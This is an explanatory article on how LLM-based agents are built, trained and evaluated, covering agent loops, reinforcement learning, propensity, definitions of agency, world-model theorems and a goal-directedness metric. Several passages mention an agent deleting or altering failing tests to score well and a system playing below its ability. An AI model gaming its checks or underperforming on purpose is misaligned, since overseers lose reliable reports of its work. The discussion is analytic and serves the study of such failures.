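# Evaluating agentic capability: how AI systems that act toward goals are tested and safeguarded

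## How a text-predicting model is made to act

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. A user might ask an agent to repair a program or compare suppliers on the web, and the agent works through many steps with little supervision. Agentic capability is the ability to reach goals in this way. It matters for safety because people find it harder to step in before a failure does harm when a system acts by itself, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

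Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only predicts text.

### Prediction

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Ordinary software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

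The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes training as giving the model some data, which it processes to predict other data. When the prediction is poor, the training procedure changes the weights slightly. Pretraining is the long first stage, and most of its data comes from the internet. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for a particular task.

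A base model given the words "The tests in auth.ts are failing" will continue them plausibly, perhaps with more of a bug report or with a forum reply that contains the correct fix. Either way, the file stays broken, because the model has only produced text and nobody has edited the code.

### A goal, some tools and a loop

Developers close that gap with three additions. The simplest is a goal, written into the context, which is everything the model can read at a given step. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reprints the prompt of a small repair agent called mini-SWE-agent. The prompt opens with "Fix the issue described below", leaves a slot for the issue text, then requires the agent to use Bash (a program that runs typed commands) and forbids changes to the tests. Training after pretraining makes a model likely to carry out such an instruction instead of continuing it in the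 same style.

A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can trigger by producing text in a fixed format. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The context includes an entry for each tool. The entry for the shell tool gives its name, a short description and its parameters (the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit). The model still outputs only tokens, but if they form a valid request, other software reads and runs it. Without tools, the model can only respond with text, according to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's description of its own coding agent.

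The other software is the scaffold, which Bolin and Anthropic both call a harness. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, runs any tool call in the output, appends the result and sends the longer context back. Anthropic describes the simplest version as a while-loop that alternates between model calls and tool calls. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost.

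Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *SWE-agent* (2024) divided software repair into finding the faulty code, editing it and testing the edit, and gave the model purpose-built commands for each step. According to the survey in *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent offers only Bash, while RepairAgent restricts which tools are available at each stage. The survey also includes Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence (locate, repair, validate) and still got competitive results.

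Agentless may not be an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for systems that follow a predefined path through the code. By that standard, a workflow can repair a bug with very little agentic capability, because a programmer has already decided the steps.

### One repair, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. The file `auth.ts` contains program code, `auth.test.ts` contains its tests, and the command `npm test` runs them.

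| Turn | In the context | The model's output | What the scaffold executes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | A request to run `npm test` | The command | A report of three failures |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first tool request and the three failures | A request to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | The two file reads | The text of both files |
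| 3 | All of that, plus both files | An edit to `auth.ts` and a request to run `npm test` again | The change to the file, then the command | All three tests pass |
| 4 | All of that, plus the edit and the passing result | A short message that the bug is fixed, with no tool request | Nothing further; the loop ends | Nothing; the user gets the message |

Everything in the "output" column is text, and the file changes only because the scaffold acts on that text. The edit in turn 3 depends on an error report that was not in the context when the run began. If the model had to write the whole repair in a single long answer at turn 1, it would have had to predict the failures without that report.

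The context grows at every step, and nothing else carries over from one step to the next. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full history with each request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. But models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so in a long run the scaffold eventually replaces the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that its agent's summaries keep the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early on. A rule such as "do not modify tests" could disappear this way in the middle of a job, even though no one withdrew it.

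The weights are the same at turn 4 as at turn 1, because training changes them and running the model does not. Claude Code can carry lessons from one session to the next, but it does so by saving notes in a text file and loading the beginning of that file into the next context. If the request were instead "Explain what auth.ts does", the same weights would produce a run with a different goal. So the goal of the task is in the context. It is harder to get evidence on whether training can also leave something like a standing goal in the weights.

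### What reinforcement learning adds

*ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, showed that a loop of this sort can work through prompting alone, without special training. The prompt contained a few human-written examples, each a record of the thoughts, actions and observations involved in solving a task, and the model continued in the same pattern. The paper also suggested reinforcement learning as a way to develop the method further.

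Pretraining is limited because it trains the model on text that other people wrote, and a published repair usually shows the finished change without the searches and wrong turns that led to it. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on the results of its own attempts. Bengio and colleagues describe the general method as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. For tasks such as mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct.

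With an agent, the thing to score is a whole run. A developer sets up a copy of a repository with a failing test, lets the model and scaffold work until they stop, and records R = 1 if the test passes and R = 0 if it does not. After many such runs the training procedure makes the actions in the better ones more probable. Write cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action the model produced there, π(aₜ | cₜ) for the probability it gave that action, and b for the average score. In the simplest version, each run then moves the weights in proportion to

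(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that action. Runs that beat the average push their actions up and the rest push theirs down.

The formula also shows where the method is crude. R arrives only once, at the end, so a pointless search early in a successful run earns as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *SWE-MILE* is an attempt to ease it for long software tasks by assigning credit at milestones. R also reflects only what the check covers, so deleting the failing test could score as well as repairing the code, unless the developer has guarded against it. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A trace of the trained agent has the same form as the table above, but training has changed how likely each action is.

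### Ability, inclination and means

The quantity π(aₜ | cₜ) is the agent's policy, the usually probabilistic rule that maps what a system observes to an action. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing that borrows the ReAct method, uses this notation and defines the context as all earlier actions and observations. At turn 2 of the repair, the policy might assign a probability of 80% to reading the two files, 15% to searching the project's recent changes and 5% to other actions (the figures are invented). The same scheme covers the reasoning that many models produce before a tool request. This reasoning doesn't change the repository, but it adds to the context and so changes the probabilities of what follows.

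The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes. In this run, it is the files, the shell and the program that runs the tests.

Affordances are the actions and tools the agent has access to. Anthropic's software lets a developer approve a tool, block it, or restrict it to certain commands, such as those that begin with `npm`. The agent in the table could not have made the repair without permission to edit files or run shell commands that write to them, and a limit of two turns would have stopped it just before the edit. When the scaffold refuses a request, it returns the refusal as text, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own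 limits.

Capability is what the system can do. Bengio and colleagues' glossary adds how competently and under what conditions, and the conditions matter a great deal for agents. The successful run is decent evidence that this model, in this scaffold, can fix a bug of this size. A failed run would have been weaker evidence that it cannot, because a clumsy tool or a tight limit on turns might have caused the failure.

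Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it could. In the repair, the relevant propensity might be to alter a test that keeps failing instead of the code. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions.

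The two call for different mathematics. In the standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency, on the other hand, can be too weak or too strong for the task, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues let θ stand for the strength of the tendency and replace the single threshold b with a band that runs from b₁ to b₂:

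σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

They then adjust the slope for narrow bands and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 in the middle. One of their test questions offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15 compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third, so a system that takes too little or too much risk will miss it. Checking before editing is probably also best in moderation, because an agent that checks too little edits files it hasn't read, and one that checks too much runs out of turns while still reading.

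Propensities also change with context. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted them in either direction in six families of models. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's code of practice for AI as one reason to study propensities, and proposes shifting them with standing instructions graded from −3 to +3. The effect of context matters for how a developer might protect the tests. The instruction "do not modify tests" acts on propensity, so a model can still output an edit to the test file. A rule in the scaffold that blocks writing to that file acts on affordances, so the same output changes nothing, provided the rule also covers shell commands, which can overwrite files.

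An observer who sees only the results cannot tell whether they reflect the model's abilities, its tendencies, or the limits placed on it. If the tests are still failing at the end, the model may not have been able to find the bug, or it may have found the bug but had no permission to edit. If no test file has changed after a hundred runs, the agent may have no tendency to tamper with tests, or the scaffold may have stopped it each time.

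The model produced the repair in `auth.ts` by the same token-by-token prediction that produces a chatbot's answer. This raises the question of whether acting toward a goal is a distinct ability or just prediction with tools attached. It is also unclear how to test for that ability, because a score on repairs like this one also reflects the model's habits, tools and scaffold. If a system does have the ability, should it be governed by limits on its tools, training that shapes its tendencies, human approval of its actions, or laws that apply above a certain level of capability?

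## How choosing actions differs from predicting

A model that accurately predicts what people do can still choose poor actions, because an action is judged by how well it serves a goal. Suppose that 70% of programmers with a failing test edit the code immediately and fix the bug half the time, while the other 30% read the file first and fix it 90% of the time. An accurate model of these programmers gives editing a probability of 0.7 and reading 0.3. If a scaffold samples actions from this model and carries them out, it fixes the bug in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% of runs. A system that chose the action most likely to fix the bug would always read first and would succeed in 90% of runs.

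Choosing an action can also be expressed mathematically as a prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats a policy as a predictor of the next action, given the history so far and a goal. A model of the environment predicts the next observation from the history and an action, and an inverse model predicts which action led from one observation to the next. All three come from a single joint distribution over actions and observations, and a model can learn them all at once through next-token training. For example, the log of a debugging session contains data for all three: commands that follow error reports, error reports that follow commands, and changes in a file with the command that caused them.

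Predicting also becomes more like choosing when the context mentions success. In the invented example, 62% of sessions end in a fix, and 27% both start with reading and end in a fix, so 44% (27/62) of the successful sessions start with reading. A model that continues the log of a successful session should therefore read first 44% of the time, up from 30%. It doesn't read first every time because it is still matching what people do. Reinforcement learning on the result of each run, in its simplest form, doesn't keep the model close to what people do. It would keep raising the probability of reading first until the model almost never edited straight away.

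A pure predictor gives an action a probability based on how often that action occurs in the data, while a system that chooses bases the probability on how much the action would advance its goal. Many real systems fall in between, which is one reason to treat agency as a matter of degree.

### Two ways of grading agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics, each a matter of degree, that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one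 another over time and/or long-range predictions.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, looks through the bibliographies and writes everything down. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant, and may not be able to. They distinguish agency from autonomy, the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but don't have agency on this account, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product.

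*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses three "pillars" instead. Affordances are the range of actions open to the system. Goal-directedness is its drive to pursue goals and its capacity to hold preferences about its environment. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning, and the paper treats planning as a special kind of reasoning.

| Aspect | Chan and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
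|---|---|---|
| Effect on the world | Directness of impact: no human stands between action and effect | Affordances: how many actions are possible |
| Pursuit of something | Goal-directedness: behaves as if built for a quantifiable objective | Goal-directedness: prefers one outcome to another |
| Looking ahead | Long-term planning | Part of intelligence |
| Freedom over method | Underspecification | No separate item |
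| Knowledge of the world | No separate item | Part of intelligence |

Both lists include goal-directedness, but with different meanings. Developers train a spam filter to score well on labelled emails. That is a quantifiable objective, so the filter has some goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' sense, but it may have none in Bengio and colleagues' sense, for reasons given below. A third meaning is how fully a system uses its abilities toward a goal. A strong chess program that plays below its strength would do badly on that measure, even though it still prefers winning to losing.

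The two analyses also combine their parts differently. For Chan and colleagues, more of each characteristic means more agency, but they give no weights, so their list can't rank a system that plans far ahead but needs approval for every step against one that acts directly on simple rules. Bengio and colleagues call an entity agentic only if it has all three pillars, and claim that removing any one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move and so has no affordances, however intelligent they are. By the three-pillar standard, such a person is not agentic, although they can still want things and make plans. The standard is therefore an odd definition of an agent, though a reasonable way to judge what a system can do to the world around it.

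Requiring a person to confirm every edit to `auth.ts` sharply reduces directness of impact. It reduces affordances less, because Bengio and colleagues count influence over people as a way of acting. They note that even a sandboxed system has some affordances through its human operators. A chatbot that only gives advice would therefore be low in directness but could have considerable affordances if many people follow its advice.

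Both lists mix ability, inclination and means. Affordances and directness depend mostly on what a developer grants, while intelligence and long-term planning are closer to ability. If a developer connects the same weights to a shell and removes the approval step, the system becomes more agentic by either list, even though it can't solve any new problems. A claim that one system is "more agentic" than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they differ in ability, inclination or means.

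### A goal as an arbitrary preference

In decision theory, a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Bengio and colleagues start from this account but include systems that maximise expected value only approximately. They define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The preference has to be arbitrary, meaning that the system could have had the opposite one. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing, but one could be built to prefer losing under the same rules.

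Their test case is a classifier, a system that assigns inputs to categories. Imagine one that reads medical scans, and a type of scan for which 40% of patients turn out to have a tumour. Let q be the probability of a tumour that the classifier outputs for such scans. If the training objective is log likelihood, which rewards a high probability on the category that turns out to be correct, the average score is

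0.4 log q + 0.6 log(1 − q)

and it is highest at q = 0.4. The data settle the answer. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this classifier is not goal-directed, because its objective follows naturally from making observations.

Now suppose the developer counts every tumour case twice. The first term becomes 0.8 log q, and the best output moves to 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. The classifier now rates a tumour as more likely than not for patients who probably don't have one. If the developer had doubled the healthy cases instead, the best output would have been 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. No observation favours 0.57 over 0.25, so the weighting introduces a preference, which comes from someone's judgement of how bad each kind of error is. That preference may be sensible, since missing a tumour is often worse than a false alarm.

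Log likelihood is itself a choice of objective, but other reasonable objectives have the same best output. If the developer instead penalises the squared difference between q and the true category (1 for a tumour, 0 for none), the best output is still 0.4. This holds only if the model has enough data and capacity to reach the best output everywhere. A small model has to make errors somewhere, and the objective affects which errors it makes. So a real classifier only approximates the ideal classifier's absence of a goal.

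The argument also depends on predictions not changing what they predict. Chan and colleagues point out that even simple predictive algorithms can follow incentives to affect the world, depending on how developers train them. A recommendation system meant to get better at predicting its users' interests might shift those interests instead. Bengio and colleagues have a similar worry about election forecasts that influence the election. Suppose a candidate would have a 20% chance of winning if the published forecast were 20%, and an 80% chance if it were 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster would have to choose between them on some other basis, and that choice would affect who wins.

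The criterion also counts some very weak cases. The double-weighted scan classifier has a preference, but it takes no steps, receives no feedback and can't do anything about a tumour. Bengio and colleagues need the other two pillars because their criterion shows only whether a system has any preference, not how strong the preference is or how well the system pursues it.

### The goal can be outside the weights

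By the same criterion, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no goal. The text describes many people with goals, but the model is trained to match all of it. Bengio and colleagues say that developers typically make models goal-directed later, through instruction tuning (further training on examples of followed instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

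They then concede that even an untuned model can be used in a goal-directed way if the scaffold puts a goal into the input at each step. The output is then a sample of what a human with that goal would presumably have written in that context. A scaffold like the one in ReAct might open the context with "Log of an engineer who wants the tests in auth.ts to pass" and execute each predicted line as a command.

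In this set-up, the whole system, including its context and scaffold, steers toward passing the tests, but the weights alone don't favor passing over failing. If the first line described an engineer who wanted the tests to fail, the same weights would predict sabotage. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal requires a persistent state that tracks which outcome the system is pursuing, and here that state is the context. They say the non-agentic predictor they propose to build could be turned into an agent in the same way if a user repeatedly asked it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carried out the answers with external software, and fed the new observations back in.

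So the difference between a predictor and an agent need not be in the weights. Finding no goal in the weights would not show that a product built on them has none, and anyone who can run the model can add the loop. Training still makes a difference. The untuned model imitates people, so it repeats common mistakes at roughly the rate they make them. Training on outcomes can remove those mistakes, but it can also leave preferences that affect behaviour even when the prompt doesn't mention a goal, and removing a line from the context won't remove those preferences.

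### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, a means of predicting how the environment will respond to an action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need to contain a predictor. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could emerge from repeated sensing and acting with no internal representation.

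Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), written P for short. These probabilities never change, and the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a desired state, or to take a certain action in that state. The goal may have to be met now, at the next step, or at any time in the future. A sequence of n of these simple goals in a fixed order has depth n. Goals can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed sequence of actions that must each work, or find an engineer and alert them.

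An agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. Few real agents are optimal, so the theorem uses a bounded agent, defined by a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal up to depth n, it has to satisfy

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any policy could achieve

If the best possible robot would repair the machine or alert the engineer 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition covers only competence. It doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or beliefs, and it doesn't depend on the agent's design or training.

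The idea of the proof is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which option it goes for. Suppose the robot can press a reset button, and each press restarts the machine with probability P = 0.7. The tester doesn't know this number. The robot's goal is to press the button ten times and either get at most r restarts or get more than r. It has to commit to an option in advance by turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r". The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

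| r | Chance of at most r restarts | Chance of more than r restarts | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot changes direction at r = 7. A tester who sees only the first moves can work out that P is between roughly 0.65 and 0.74, because other values would put the change at a different r. The tester can do this without asking the robot for a probability or examining its internals. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the transition probabilities of the whole environment.

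An imperfect robot may change direction at a different value of r than a perfect one would. At r = 7, turning right gives a 0.38 chance of success, which is 62% of the best available chance. A robot with δ = 0.1 must reach 90% of the best chance, so it still has to turn left. A robot with δ = 0.4 needs only 60%, so it could turn right at r = 7 and change direction at r = 8. The tester would then slightly overestimate P.

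### How accurate the recovered model is

For a policy with failure rate δ up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the difference between the recovered probability and the true one is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

At n = 5, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/3.6), or about 0.37, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, which is close to useless. At n = 51, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11, so the estimate must be between about 0.39 and 0.61.

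The number of trials explains these figures. Each trial uses two sub-goals (go to the state and take the action, then get the required outcome), and the opening move uses one more. Depth 5 therefore allows 2 trials and depth 51 allows 25. In 25 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.1, and dividing by √(1 − δ) gives the 0.11 above. In this sense, competence at goals of depth 51 provides about as much information about each transition as observing it 25 times.

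A high failure rate raises the bound but doesn't remove it. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) has the same bound of 0.11 if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve long goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned a highly accurate model.

For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. When P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability. The agent could meet its standard of competence without distinguishing an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens, or from one that happens three times in a hundred. This gap is significant if the rare event is, say, a command that wipes a disk, because good performance on ordinary goals doesn't imply that the agent's policy reflects the risk.

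The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of n either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate this assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

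### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the bound is infinite, which might only reflect a limitation of the proof method. Richens and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if a myopic agent is optimal for every such goal, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1 given its policy.

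A one-step choice depends only on which action is best. If button A restarts the machine with probability 0.9 and button B with probability 0.8, an optimal myopic robot presses A. It also presses A if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. The choice shows that A is at least as good as B, but not how often either button works, which we would need to know to simulate the machine. With a longer goal, the robot might have to decide whether pressing A several times is more likely to work than going to find an engineer. That decision depends on how often A works, so it gives information about that probability.

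This gives some support to including long-term planning in a definition of agency, as Chan and colleagues do, because one-step and many-step choices require different knowledge. But the second theorem still allows myopic agents to have world models. For example, a system that only decides whether to open an umbrella could use forecasts from a weather model. It would have an excellent world model, but its choices would reveal almost none of it.

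### Random choices and hidden states

The first theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the full state of their environment. Language models usually pick tokens at random from a distribution, and a coding agent sees only the files and messages it has requested. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs.

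For agents that act at random, δ has to be below 0.5. An agent that chose by fair coin toss on every either-or goal would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and a tester would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the tester can look at which option the agent favours, but the error bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, Cifuentes's formula gives about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent. At depth 5 it gives more than 1, which rules nothing out. Random agents can manage with less exact knowledge, but they still need some as the goals get longer.

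Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goals in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, since ten presses can produce seven restarts in 120 different orders. His version needs only two, such as "the button works on the first press" and "the button fails s times in a row". If P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). Those two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

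The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them, and that they have no deadline. After its first move the agent can wander at random, and it will eventually visit the right state and take the right action often enough. Its only real decision is which option to bet on at the start, and it needs P for that. It can achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so.

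The result would not hold if the goals instead referred to what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be optimal for all such goals even if its policy contained no information about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Users usually judge a task by a result somebody can see, such as a passing test, and they don't wait indefinitely, so the extension is weaker evidence about coding or web agents than its title suggests.

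### Agents that are competent only in places

The assumption that δ stays fixed as goals get longer is also a problem. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a goal, at some depth, where it falls short of the required standard. For example, an agent that does 95% as well as the best policy at one step, and has to repeat that step 45 times, achieves only 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%, of the best success rate.

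This weakens the remark by Richens and colleagues that any δ below 1 yields an arbitrarily accurate model once n is large enough. For the agents that Lu and colleagues describe, no single δ covers all depths unless the agent is perfect. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns a fixed depth and allows agents to use the whole history.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Completing a task on the web often depends on a single step, such as logging in or selecting the right version of a product, and an agent can succeed while its model of everything irrelevant is wrong. Their procedure uses goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on the transition in question. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most δ, with δ below 0.5, the error is at most

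1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 25 trials, this is about 0.055, half of the 0.11 above. More trials can't bring it below about 0.03, because the second term doesn't depend on n. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input and certifies a transition only if the agent's choices fit that probability. So testers can use it to check an agent's knowledge of steps they already understand, such as a login page, but not to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

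Current agents seem more likely to have this kind of patchy knowledge than a single accurate model of everything. If so, an agent's success in one part of an environment is poor evidence of what it knows about another part.

### From predictive knowledge to action

Together, the theorems support the claim that competence at a range of long goals requires predictive knowledge of the transitions those goals depend on. They do not establish that a system with predictive knowledge will act, or act well if it does.

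Accurate prediction is not enough for choosing good actions, as the game of Go shows. Bengio and colleagues note that the rules of Go fit on about one page of code. A program with those rules has a perfect world model, since it can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move. But finding the best move is computationally infeasible, and playing at a strong human level takes a comparatively large neural network. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might likewise have learned an accurate world model and still fail because it plans badly. In that case, their method could fail to detect the model at all.

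Even a perfect planner needs a goal, and in the theorem somebody supplies it from outside. Given the opposite goal, the same agent would have to pursue that just as well. The result is therefore about ability and leaves open whether the agent has any lasting preference of its own. Refusal would also count as failure, so an agent that could carry out a task but declined to would have a success rate of zero and a δ of 1 for that goal, the same as an incompetent agent.

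Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A chess network that proposes a move instantly and a chess program that searches thousands of continuations could have the same policy, and the theorem would apply equally to both. For an agent built around a language model, the policy also belongs to the whole system. If the agent chooses actions by running a simulator as a tool, most of the predictive knowledge could be in the simulator.

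The theorem implies very little about the repair of `auth.ts`. The run had four turns, and the error bound is close to useless at that depth. The theorem also assumes a known level of performance across a whole family of goals, whereas this was a single success. An agent that reliably completed many variations of projects with dozens of dependent steps would be much stronger evidence of predictive knowledge, provided the environment behaved at least roughly like the idealised one.

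The theorem is still more informative than some older results. Leonard Savage's representation theorem shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising some utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that these beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment, and that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They object similarly to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. That theorem's "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

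This result completes a set of three inferences. Someone who knows the environment and the goal can work out a good policy, which is ordinary planning. Someone who knows the environment and the policy can try to infer the goal, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who knows the goal and the policy can recover the environment, as in the reset-button example. The last two inferences generally require observations across several environments or several goals. From only a record of what an agent did, an observer often can't tell whether the agent had an unusual goal or a mistaken model of the world.

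## Measuring how fully a system uses its abilities toward a goal

A score of 60 bugs fixed out of 100 doesn't show whether the agent was unable to fix the other 40 or stopped testing too early on some of them. A time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, has the same ambiguity because it is also calculated from scores. A developer who treats 60% as the limit of the system's ability could badly underestimate it if a different prompt or a little more training would make the agent keep testing.

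If an agent keeps behaving as it did in the test, only its performance matters, since an agent that pursues a harmful goal badly does little harm, whatever the reason. But new prompts from users or further training by developers can change how hard an agent works at a task without giving it any new skill.

Psychologists face a similar problem when testing people, and some of their tests depend more on persistence than on skill. In a progressive ratio task, each reward is the same size but takes more work to earn than the last, and the tester records when the person stops. In another test, people try to make words from sets of scrambled letters, some of which can't form a word, and the tester records how long they keep trying.

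*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to language models and adds a correction for ability. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. More goal-directedness is not always better, and Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud.

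### Actual performance and possible performance

The measure, GD, compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

The return is the total reward on a task, such as the height of a tower, and each term is an average over many runs. An agent that does no better than random actions has a GD of 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1. A negative value means the agent does worse than random. A value above 1 means the tester has underestimated the agent's abilities.

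The tests take place in a simulated world of blocks, each with a random height between 5 and 10 cm. In some tasks the agent isn't given the heights and has to measure the blocks. It can take any number of measurements, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10% of the block's height.

Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. A block averages 7.5 cm, so two random blocks make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The tallest of three blocks averages 8.75 cm and the middle one 7.5 cm, so the best tower averages 16.25 cm. Now take an agent whose measuring skill would allow an average of 16.1 cm, because it sometimes confuses blocks of similar height, and suppose that its towers actually average 15.8 cm (these last two figures are illustrative). Then

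GD = (15.8 − 15.0) / (16.1 − 15.0) = 0.8 / 1.1 ≈ 0.73

Compared with a perfect builder, the same agent would score 0.8/1.25, or 0.64. The higher figure accounts for its imperfect measuring. If its skill had limited it to 15.8 cm, the same towers would have given it a GD of 1, even though it often missed the best tower.

### Estimating what an agent's abilities allow

A tester can observe the towers an agent builds and easily work out what random choices would produce. The best return the agent's abilities allow is harder to find, because the agent may not use them fully in any run. Everitt and colleagues estimate this return from subtasks that each test one of the abilities involved.

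For the two-block tower, the subtask is Height Estimation. The model's only goal is to find the height of one block, and the tester records the error in its final answer. A Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many random draws, then works out how well an agent with errors of that size would build if it always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest:

1. Take the true heights from one of the model's actual runs, say 9.0, 8.6 and 8.4 cm, along with the height of the tower it built in that run.
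2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height. Errors of +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 cm give estimates of 9.1, 8.3 and 8.6 cm.
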